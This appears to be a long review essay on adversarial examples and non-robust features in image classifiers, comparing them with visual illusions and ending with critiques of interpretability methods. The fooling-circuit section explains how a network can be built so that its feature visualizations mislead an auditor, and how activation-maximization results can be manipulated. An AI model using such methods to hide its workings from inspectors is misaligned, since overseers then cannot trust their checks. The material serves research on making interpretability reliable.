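To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Under the fixed rule, for example, every picture of a bird carries the label "cat". The researchers used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs of animals into nine groups. The new networks' accuracies on ordinary test images were:

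| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, labels moved by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because 118 of the 203 original categories in Restricted ImageNet are dogs, so a network that happened to favour dogs could easily beat 11%.

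This supports the theory because the new network can do well in the test only if the perturbations contain something that also occurs in real pictures of the target class. Suppose instead that the first network had a meaningless quirk and labelled any image containing a certain speckle "cat". A new network could learn that association from the relabelled images, but it wouldn't help in the test, because ordinary photographs of cats wouldn't contain the speckle.

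The fixed rule makes the test harder because the visible content of the training images consistently predicts the wrong label. A network that learned from that content would call every bird in the test a cat and get nothing right. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time, and the label paired with the visible content in training only 16.2% of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with attacks built on an adversarially trained network, which should depend much less on non-robust features. Under the fixed rule, the new network's accuracy fell to 5.8%, and it gave the moved label 65.5% of the time, so the procedure alone doesn't produce the effect. The effect also isn't peculiar to the usual test images. On CIFAR-10.1, a set that other researchers collected later, the networks from the main experiment scored 55% with random labels and 44% with the fixed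 rule.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, accepts that the features are more than accidents of one training set. It suggests that we may miss them because our eyes are less acute or because we can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image.

The experiment supports an association claim, that the data contain predictive patterns and networks can learn to link them with labels. This claim is unusually limited because nobody can say what the patterns look like. A researcher can test a link between an object and a label by pasting the object into a photograph, but can't do the same with a pattern known only as something PGD added. The experiment also doesn't identify the mechanism. It doesn't show which layers perform the computation, and the network might store the patterns in overlapping directions, as Gorton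 and Lewis would expect. Because the new network had little else to learn from, its accuracy doesn't measure how much a normally trained network relies on these patterns when it classifies an ordinary photograph.

The theory does offer a simple explanation of transfer. Two networks that learn from similar data should pick up similar non-robust features, so an attack that reverses these features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on attacked images made with one ResNet-50 and the fixed rule. The ResNet-50's attacks most often fooled the kinds that learned most from these images.

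### Taking non-robust features out of the data

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training data should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can edit such features out directly, so Ilyas and colleagues let an adversarially trained network decide what to keep. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's second-to-last layer:

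minimize ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

Here g gives the activations and x′ is the image under construction, which then receives the label of x. Features that the robust network uses should now match the label. Any others come from the unrelated starting image, so they should predict nothing. For comparison, the researchers built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinarily trained network. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, with L2 limits on the attacks, were:

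| Training | Ordinary images | Attacks, ε = 0.25 | Attacks, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the fragility of an ordinarily trained network depends at least partly on its data. The images are unlikely to have encoded the robust network's weights, because networks of other designs gave the same results. The 48.2% is still far below the robust network's 82.5%, and this gap later became one of the main arguments against the theory.

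### Other ways to learn from wrong labels

In August 2019 the journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but then reproduced the relabelling result with their own code. The debate was therefore mostly about what the result means.

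Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the version with random labels can also teach a network ordinary, robust features. Suppose that a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can move it by 0.1. Among images relabelled "cat" at random, the original values average zero, so the attack raises the average to +0.1, a weak but consistent signal in the right direction. Under the fixed rule, the images relabelled "cat" all show dogs, so the average is −0.9 and the feature misleads the new network.

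Goh measured the leak with ten features that provably resist small perturbations. A linear classifier limited to these features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random labels, but 6.8% after training on the fixed rule. Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, which was the result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, so the leak may matter more than it appears from this comparison. The fixed rule gives better evidence, although its accuracies are lower.

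Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) challenges Ilyas and colleagues' definition of such features. Under that definition, a mixture of a robust, predictive feature and a fragile one that predicts nothing can count as useful but non-robust, even though its predictive part is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that such mixtures can't explain the result with the fixed rule, because an attack would reverse only the useless part. The predictive part would stay with the original class, and the new network would learn to link it with the wrong label.

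*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images have not been perturbed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% accuracy, then collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these mistakes scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained to recognize handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels recognized 91% of real digits.

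Wallace concluded that a network's answers, even the wrong ones, contain information about what it has learned, and that another network can recover some of it, a process called distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they think this transfer of features is exactly what happens in their own experiment. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, and a new network could learn the link between green and frogs from that mistake. The first network must therefore have learned something useful before its errors can pass it on. This seems right, and it doesn't undermine the association claim. But Wallace's results show that a relabelling experiment can succeed without non-robust features, so the case for those features depends on the perturbations and on the comparison with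 the robust network.

### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

If any set of labels from the first network were enough to pass on its knowledge, every successful attack should teach a new network something. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that don't. PGD, when it turns a dog into a plane, may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such useful hints, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task and searched for perturbations that fooled the first network while the other ten still gave the correct answer. The search minimizes

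loss(first network, target class) + average loss(other networks, correct class)

Nakkiran then tried the attacks on a freshly trained network, and repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Fools the first network | Fools a fresh network | Relabelling: correct labels | Relabelling: moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
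| Nakkiran's, L∞ limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks fooled the first network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a newly trained one. The network trained on them learned from the images' visible content rather than the perturbations, so it predicted the moved labels. Some attacks therefore exploit weaknesses specific to one network, which Nakkiran calls bugs. An attack's success alone doesn't show whether it used a pattern from the data.

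In the rows for PGD with the L∞ limit, the new network's predictions matched the visible content more often than the perturbations, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found with a smaller L2 limit. Both kinds of information were present, and which one the network used more depended on the attack.

Nakkiran also invented a task with no fragile pattern to learn. Every image is nearly all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But a ResNet18 trained until it memorized the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the mislabelled images.

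Engstrom and colleagues agree that attacks can come from bugs, and say they never meant to deny this or to blame the dataset alone. They argue that fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable through features that do predict the label. They also count Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the attacks that failed to transfer.

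### Other training methods

A network can learn from images without labels, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are any use to such a network. They took up the datasets built by matching activations, and compared ordinary training with three methods that use no labels:

- contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image
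- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of an image
- diffusion, in which it removes noise from an image

They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for the robust dataset and 0.31 for the non-robust one. But in the original experiment, which used ordinary training, the two datasets had led to similar accuracies.

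Non-robust features can also be specific to how a network was trained. When Li and colleagues extracted such features from a contrastive network, another contrastive network could use them to reach 60.0% accuracy, but an ordinarily trained network reached only 18.7%. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs that were trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. They therefore call non-robust features shortcuts tied to a training method, and compare them with a planted pattern that predicts a label only because someone put it there.

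The comparison goes too far in one respect, since nobody planted these patterns and they predict the labels of untouched photographs. Part of the drop may also come from how the test works. In the non-robust dataset, the visible object is unrelated to the label. A method that never uses labels will probably learn mostly about visible objects, so its features would give the linear classifier little information about the label. The drop would then show that the patterns are faint compared with the rest of the image, which everyone already agreed on, and not that they fail to predict the label. The finding about transfer is harder to explain away. If networks trained differently on the same data don't share a vulnerability, a pattern's presence in the data can't fully explain the attack.

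Li and colleagues also tested the robust dataset with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. With ordinary training and an L∞ limit of 4/255, accuracy under attack was about 12%, and it was lower with the other methods. They concluded that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability.

### Newer tests

Researchers now widely accept the theory's central claims that ordinary data contain predictive patterns people miss, that networks learn these patterns, and that standard attacks often exploit them. Recent studies have extended the theory to new kinds of images and tried to measure how many attacks it explains.

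Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. Every new network scored well above chance. One reached 59% on tissue slides, against 11% by chance, and another reached 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, against 50% by chance. They used only random labels, so some of this accuracy may come from the leak that Goh described.

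They also found that adversarially trained networks, which should mostly ignore non-robust features, were between 2 and 12 percentage points less accurate than normally trained networks on ordinary medical images. But the adversarially trained networks usually did better on images with blur, noise or altered contrast. On degraded images from one set of retinal scans, their accuracy was 61%, compared with 28% for normally trained networks. This suggests that non-robust features help normally trained networks on clean images but make them less accurate on degraded ones, though adversarial training may change other things about a network too.

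In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to sort individual attacks into those that use patterns from the data and those that exploit bugs. They first reproduced both sides of the 2019 dispute. On CIFAR-10, new networks scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. With Nakkiran's kind of attack, the scores were 11.3% and 7.8%.

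For each attack, they measured how far it shifted the average output of four other networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They divided this shift by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack changed the other networks' outputs about as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would, and a score near 0 suggests a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which searches for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

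| L∞ limit on the attack | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The faintest successful attacks on ordinary networks are mostly bugs, while nearly all the stronger ones use patterns that the networks share. However, an attack that uses a real pattern in the data would be scored as a bug if only one of the networks had learned that pattern.

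Two further results still suggest that the distinction is real. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured images attacked with ordinary PGD, 95% kept the attacker's label, but 86% of the images with Nakkiran-style attacks returned to the correct label. SAM also reduced the number of bugs without making the shared patterns harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average L2 perturbation of 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. If both kinds of attack had the same cause, SAM would probably have affected both.

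Training on the robust dataset gives much less protection than adversarial training. At a limit of 8/255, accuracy under attack was 2.0% for a network trained on the robust dataset and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues expected bugs to explain the gap, but fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the first network scored below 0.1, so most of them seemed to use non-robust features, which the dataset was supposed to have removed. The researchers then built another dataset by matching the first network's activations, and its images looked much more like the original non-robust dataset than the robust one. Their explanation is that robust features are partly made up of fragile ones, so a new network can learn the fragile parts and ignore the rest. If so, whether a feature is robust depends on how a network processes the image as well as on what the image contains.

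## The view that artificial failures say little about ordinary operation

Some researchers read errors as signs of a system's wiring and others as signs of what it has learned, but both assume that the processes behind an error also handle ordinary inputs. Sceptics in both fields doubt this because an illusion or an optimized input can put a system into a state that it rarely or never reaches otherwise, and what happens there may have little to do with how the system normally works. In vision research, sceptics have mostly questioned displays that leave out the information people usually rely on. Researchers who study neural networks can test the objection more directly because they can alter a network and follow what an optimized image does inside it.

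### Illusions as products of poor displays

The American psychologist James J. Gibson founded the ecological approach to perception, which holds that people normally see the world much as it is. As someone moves around, the light reaching their eyes changes in regular ways. Gibson argued that these changes contain enough information to determine the sizes, shapes and distances of things, so the visual system does not have to guess, contrary to what Helmholtz thought. Zavagno, Daneyko and Actis-Grosso (2015), in *Mishaps, errors, and cognitive experiences*, list the conditions in which Gibson expected people to misperceive. The information may be scarce, as in many laboratory experiments, or something may distort it, as water does when it makes a stick look bent. A picture may combine it arbitrarily, or long exposure to one stimulus may have changed how the sense organs respond. They write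 that, on this view, illusions are "mishaps" and almost pointless to study for their own sake.

In 1979 Brian Rogers and Maureen Graham reported that people can see the shape of a solid surface from motion parallax alone, in which near things shift more than distant ones when the head moves. A few years later, Irvin Rock and Deborah Wheeler seemed to find the opposite. They asked people in a dark room to look with one eye at nine glowing discs, set at three distances, while moving their heads 15 cm from side to side. Many did not see the true layout. Rogers, a vision scientist at Oxford, replies in *When is an illusion not an illusion?* (2022) that people live among surfaces rather than discs hanging in the dark, and that it isn't obvious what this failure implies about everyday vision.

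Another objection concerns experiments that remove sources of information one at a time. If people can still judge distance when only one source is left, it doesn't follow that they use that source in everyday life, because they may rely on it only when the others are missing. In 2008, Mark Mon-Williams and Geoffrey Bingham compared judgements of distance under full and restricted viewing. People used an object's height in their field of view when they had no better information, but showed no sign of using it otherwise. The restricted experiment correctly showed that people can use height, but it was a poor guide to whether they normally do.

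One difficulty with the ecological objection is telling a poor display from a rich one before seeing how people cope with it. Rogers and Graham's display also offered only one source of information about depth, yet people saw the surfaces correctly. Gunnar Johansson showed that people can recognize a walking person from a few moving points of light. Rogers reports a reviewer's suggestion that displays lie on a continuum, and that the information available for a task may matter more than how bare the display looks. That seems right, but if we measure the information by whether people succeed, we can't then explain their failures by a lack of it.

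Adding information doesn't always remove the error either. DeLucia and Hochberg stood wooden fins on a floor, and these produced the Müller-Lyer illusion even in full view. The Ames room is a lopsided room that looks rectangular through a peephole. Rogers expected the illusion to fail when observers opened their second eye, which gives them information about the room's true shape, but they still saw the shape suggested by the misleading perspective.

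The sceptics' own experiments don't always use natural scenes either. Zavagno remembers a talk in which a follower of Gibson called for more ecological experiments and then presented experiments that used Gabor patches, which are small blurred patterns of stripes. Zavagno sees no reason to consider a Gabor patch more ecological than the Müller-Lyer figure.

Colour matching is perhaps the clearest counterexample. Two patches of light side by side are about as artificial as a display can be, but matching them revealed how many types of receptor people use every day. The inference worked because cones respond to light in the same way in a laboratory as in a garden. Such inferences therefore depend on having good reason to think that the relevant part of the system works in the same way on both kinds of input. For most illusions, nobody knows enough about that part to say whether it does.

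### Whether "illusion" names one kind of thing

Rogers also objects to the word "illusion", usually defined as a mismatch between perception and reality, because there is often more than one reality to compare perception with. In Edward Adelson's checker shadow picture, a dark square in the light and a light square in shadow send the same amount of light to the eye, yet look very different. Observers misjudge the amount of light but correctly perceive the surfaces of the depicted checkerboard. Adversarial examples can also be judged by more than one standard. A network that labels a pig an airliner is wrong by the standard of what people see, but on Ilyas and colleagues' account, it may have correctly detected a pattern typical of airliners.

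Rogers sorts the effects that people call illusions into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Why Rogers would not call them illusions |
|---|---|---|
| Facsimiles | Ames room, checker shadow | The eye receives the same light as it would from a real scene of the kind people see |
| Ordinary workings of the system | Metamers, lights too dim to see, aftereffects | They follow from how the visual system is built |
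| Artificial, poor or ambiguous displays | Müller-Lyer and Ponzo figures | The display lacks information that people normally use |

The Ames room is the purest facsimile. From the peephole, it sends the eye the same pattern of light as a rectangular room, so no observer or machine could tell the two apart. Rogers argues that it therefore can't reveal anything that a rectangular room wouldn't. The room is famous for making one person look like a giant and another like a dwarf, but Rogers got the same effect by pasting two pictures of identical twins, at different sizes, into the corners of a photograph of a normal room.

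Only the third group fits the sceptical conclusion well. Metamers arise from the ordinary workings of the visual system, so they are evidence of how it works, whatever they are called. *From perceptual organization to visual illusions and back* finds no dividing line between illusions and ordinary perceptual organization. If it is right, nobody can dismiss illusions as a class by attributing them to special processes. Rogers doesn't want to abandon artificial displays either. He cites the Pulfrich pendulum, which swings in a flat arc but seems to move in an ellipse when the viewer covers one eye with a dark filter. The effect reveals differences in how quickly the eyes' signals reach the brain.

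*The Nature of Illusions* summarizes Rogers's position as the claim that there are no illusions as such, only varying levels of information about what is there. Dejan Todorović, a perception researcher, agrees that the usual definition covers too much but wants to narrow the category rather than abolish it. His 2020 framework counts a figure as a classical illusion if changing its context alters how an unchanged target looks. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the fins are the context and the line between them is the target. Metamers fail this test because they involve no context. Rogers replies that "context" is a label rather than an explanation, and that the visual system may not divide a scene into targets and contexts at all.

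The dispute became sharper in 2018, when the vision scientist Oliver Braddick published an editorial whose title asked whether illusion research was an "infantile disorder", a phrase borrowed from Lenin. He was responding to a compendium that Todorović had edited with Arthur Shapiro. Braddick asked what researchers gain by treating all illusions as one category, though he did not object to studying any particular illusion. A good theory of the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, would not help explain colour contrast. He had made a related point in 1972, that the same mechanisms presumably produce accurate and inaccurate perception, so researchers should divide the subject by function rather than by whether perception is accurate.

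One published reply accepted the example but denied that it proved anything. A theory of one colour effect may not help explain another, but nobody concludes that colour vision is a useless category. The reply added that comparing different kinds of illusion can suggest common mechanisms. For example, a grey patch looks darker on a white background, and a circle looks smaller among large circles. In both cases, the surroundings make the target look more different from them than it is. Gregory's hypothesis that illusions come from misapplied constancy also needs a general word for illusions. Rogers (2019) commented in *Perception* the following year, in *Where Have All the Illusions Gone?*

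Both sides can be right, because a broad category can suggest hypotheses even if evidence about one member doesn't automatically apply to the others. The same caution applies to adversarial examples, which researchers also define by the error rather than its cause. Experiments by Nakkiran and by Crawford and colleagues suggest that some attacks exploit patterns in the data and others exploit quirks of a single network, so explaining one attack doesn't explain attacks in general.

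### Gregory's radio

Gregory, who studied illusions as clues to how the brain works, also gave a well-known warning against a related inference. In a 1961 essay, *The Brain as an Engineering Problem*, he pointed out that removing any one of several resistors can make a radio howl, but it doesn't follow that the resistor's job was to suppress howls. He was criticising physiologists who damaged a region of the brain, saw a new behaviour appear, and concluded that they had found a "suppressor region" for that behaviour.

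A simple feedback circuit shows how this can happen. Suppose a little of an amplifier's output leaks back into its input, and with the resistor in place each trip round the circuit halves the stray signal. A signal of 1 falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and dies away. If removing the resistor increases the amplification so that each trip multiplies the signal by 1.2, it grows to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on until the amplifier reaches its limit. The resistor's purpose may simply have been to set the right amplification for speech and music. Removing it does cause a howl, but it is a mistake to turn this sensitivity claim into a mechanism claim about what the resistor does while the radio is working.

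An adversarial attack changes only the input, but it can make a network's units behave in ways they never do on ordinary photographs. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) studied units that seemed to detect particular objects or parts of objects. They made ten adversarial versions of each of 50,000 photographs. For each unit, they picked out the 1% of the photographs and the 1% of the adversarial images that activated it most. One unit in the image classifier VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in the photographs. In the adversarial set, it responded to pictures of many different things, most of which the attack had caused the network to label as birds. It did not respond to real birds that the attack had caused the network to label as something else.

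Dong and colleagues concluded that units that seem to detect objects such as birds' heads don't truly do so, and detect only patches that help to separate the categories. A sceptic could accept every result but reply that the unit may still detect birds' heads in photographs, and that the attack may have activated it in a way that no photograph does. In that case, the unit's response to a disguised teapot is an artefact of the attack. The experiment does refute the claim that the unit works as a bird's-head detector on every image. But it doesn't show which account is right for ordinary images, because both predict the same activations there.

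### Building a network whose visualizations mislead

An image classifier can behave completely differently on artificial inputs than on ordinary ones, as Geirhos and colleagues showed by adding "fooling circuits" to one. They designed the circuits to change the picture a visualization method produces for a unit without changing what the unit does on relevant test data, and they call a method unreliable if someone can do this.

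Suppose that unit F responds to feathers, and that someone wants its visualization to show a donut. The network already has a unit D that responds to donuts. The builder adds a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization, and then connects three more units:

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant, and A takes over F's place in the network. With k = 100 and some made-up activations, the circuit gives:

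| Input | E | F | D | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Image partway through a search | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

On photographs, A always equals F, so it responds to feathers and ignores donuts. During a search, A equals D, so the gradient leads towards a donut. The classifier can easily distinguish search images from photographs, because a search begins with random noise and ends with an image that still looks nothing like a photograph. It correctly classified 99.49% of images that it had not trained on.

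Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the final layer of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) a circuit of this kind. They could make each unit display a different unit's picture, or replace D with a new unit tuned to an arbitrary image such as the Mona Lisa. The network's top-1 accuracy (how often its highest score goes to the correct category) fell slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%, because the classifier occasionally made mistakes.

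A second method needed no classifier. The researchers added components to the image-recognition network ResNet-50 that become active only when the original unit is activated much more strongly than any photograph activates it. Feature visualization usually reaches such levels, so the added components determined the pictures it produced. The pictures for all 512 units in one layer were nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

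These results show that fooling circuits can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The researchers knew what each unit did on photographs because they had arranged it, and they say that such deception may rarely be plausible in practice. They give the example of a company that wants to hide something from an outside auditor. But the second method does depend on a fact about an ordinary network. The search drives the network's units far beyond the range that photographs produce, so what the units do there doesn't happen on photographs.

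Defenders of feature visualization can reply that nobody should use the visualizations alone. The Distill article that popularized the method warned that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and used photographs to check the guess that one unit responded to fur. The same check would expose the fooling circuit, because the photographs that activate the unit show feathers while its visualization shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining photographs with visualizations, and would use visualizations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

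A determined adversary could defeat the check. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues retrained the classifier AlexNet so that entirely different photographs most strongly activated the units in one layer, and its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Comparing the two kinds of evidence is still a sensible precaution for networks that nobody has tampered with.

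### Comparing the paths through an unaltered network

The fooling circuit works by sending photographs and optimized images along different paths, so Geirhos and colleagues next asked whether the same separation occurs in an unmanipulated network. If the visualization for the category "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do.

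They used the final layer of an unaltered Inception-V1, where each unit stands for one known category. For every earlier layer, they measured how similarly two images activate its units, using a correlation between the rankings of the activations. They then rescaled the result:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average similarity between a category's visualization and photographs of that category, s_same is the similarity between photographs of the same category, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different categories. If these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the score would be 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. A score of 1 means the visualization is as typical of its category as another photograph, and a score of 0 means that, at that layer, a picture made for "cat" is no more similar to a photograph of a cat than to one of a pizza.

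The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a good drawing of a cat can have different edges and colours from a photograph, but the low scores extended to layers that other researchers describe as responding to parts of objects. The rise near the end is weak evidence for the method, because the search explicitly optimized the activation of the final unit, which makes some resemblance in the layers just before it hard to avoid.

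The test may be too harsh because it compares whole layers, and photographs of the same category tend to share backgrounds as well as objects. A visualization that showed only a cat would score lower for leaving out the sofa in the background. But if the network uses the sofa to recognize cats, a visualization without one doesn't fully explain how the network recognizes them. The result is strong evidence against the claim that these visualizations show how the network processes photographs, though it is consistent with the weaker claim that they show something the unit responds to.

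It also covers only one network and one way of making visualizations. Newer methods may do better, particularly those that keep a balance of coarse and fine detail close to that of real photographs. Even a good score would not prove a method reliable. Geirhos and colleagues compare their test to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't show that a patient is healthy.

### What the extremes of a function leave open

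The third part of the argument is mathematical. Geirhos and colleagues assume that the search works perfectly, finding the inputs that activate a unit most and least, and the unit's activation for each. They then ask how well anyone could use this information to predict the unit's activation for some other input.

If one unit's activation is x and another's is x¹⁰, for inputs between 0 and 1, both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. A perfect search for these extremes would therefore return the same results for both units. At x = 0.8, however, the first activation is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11. Someone who knew only the extremes couldn't tell whether a unit's activation at 0.8 was nearer to its maximum or its minimum.

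If activations lie between 0 and 1, a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem shows that for neural networks, no method of guessing from the extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For example, one function might rise to nearly 1 just after x = 0 and stay there, while another stays near 0 until just before x = 1. Both have the same extremes, but in the middle one is close to 1 and the other is close to 0, so any guess there must be wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them.

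Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What is known about the function | Can the extremes predict its value elsewhere? | Can they show whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It never decreases as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
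| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |

The functions x and x¹⁰ are both convex and never decrease on this range, so they illustrate two of these rows. The functions 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ and 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂, with each input between 0 and 1, illustrate the linear case with several inputs. Both are greatest at (1, 1) and least at (0, 0), but at (1, 0) the first equals 0.75 and the second 0.25. The locations of the extremes therefore don't reveal the sizes of the weights, just as the best perturbation in an attack with an L∞ limit reveals their signs but not their sizes.

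A guarantee that fails in the worst case may still hold in most cases. The theorem shows that for any unit, some other function has the same extremes but behaves very differently in between. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce that function. Even the row for trained networks, which covers networks that minimize their loss on a set of data, shows only that a misleading network exists. If researchers found that visualizations usually predicted how strongly new photographs activate a unit, the theorem would not refute that evidence.

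It does rule out relying on the search alone to show that the picture is representative. Confidence in that has to come from something else, such as knowledge of how trained networks usually behave, or photographs that activate the unit moderately or not at all. Teller gave much the same advice about cells in the visual cortex.

### Dormant pathways

A search can also optimize a change to a network's internal activations instead of its input. It usually builds on a technique called activation patching:

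1. Run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one part of it.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activations with the stored ones.
3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part matters for recalling where landmarks are.

Many researchers replace a model's activations along one direction, using gradients to find the direction that changes the answer most. They then conclude that the model stores the information there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find a direction that changes the answer even though the model doesn't use it.

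Their smallest example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit carries the signal but has no connection to the output. The second has a connection but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third does the work. Suppose that the network is running on an input of 1, and that someone patches in values from a run on an input of 5:

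| Values copied from the other run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mixture of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch compares the two runs along the direction (1, 1, 0). The runs differ by 4 in the first unit and not at all in the second, and the patch spreads this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The 2 added to the second unit, which is dormant, is then doubled on its way to the output. The result is the same as if the patch had targeted the right unit, but no input could produce the hidden state (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is always zero.

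Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something over, so the next word should be "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model predicts the name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass a signal about the order of the names to heads in later layers, and one block of units in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. The search nevertheless found a direction in that block that seemed to control the order of the names. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output and through which the signal must pass. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

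| Where the patch acts | Optimized direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | All the activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

For the block in layer 8, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no connection to the output. The last column provides stronger evidence. Replacing all the activations also replaces the values along the optimized direction, but the effect disappeared, just as the smudges disappeared from Geier's wavy grid although their supposed cause was still there. Replacing all the activations also leaves the block in a state that a real sentence produced, while replacing one direction does not. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the search's success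 can't depend on anything the block had learned.

The same pattern appeared with facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. This may explain why research on model editing has found that changing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the search method, which several of them had developed. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as genuine discoveries about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test for an illusion is faulty. The test removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output and checks whether the rest still works. In the small network, everyone agrees that the third unit is responsible for the output, but only (0, 0.4, 0.2) of its direction remains after the removal.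 Patching along that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so this direction fails the test even though everyone accepts it.

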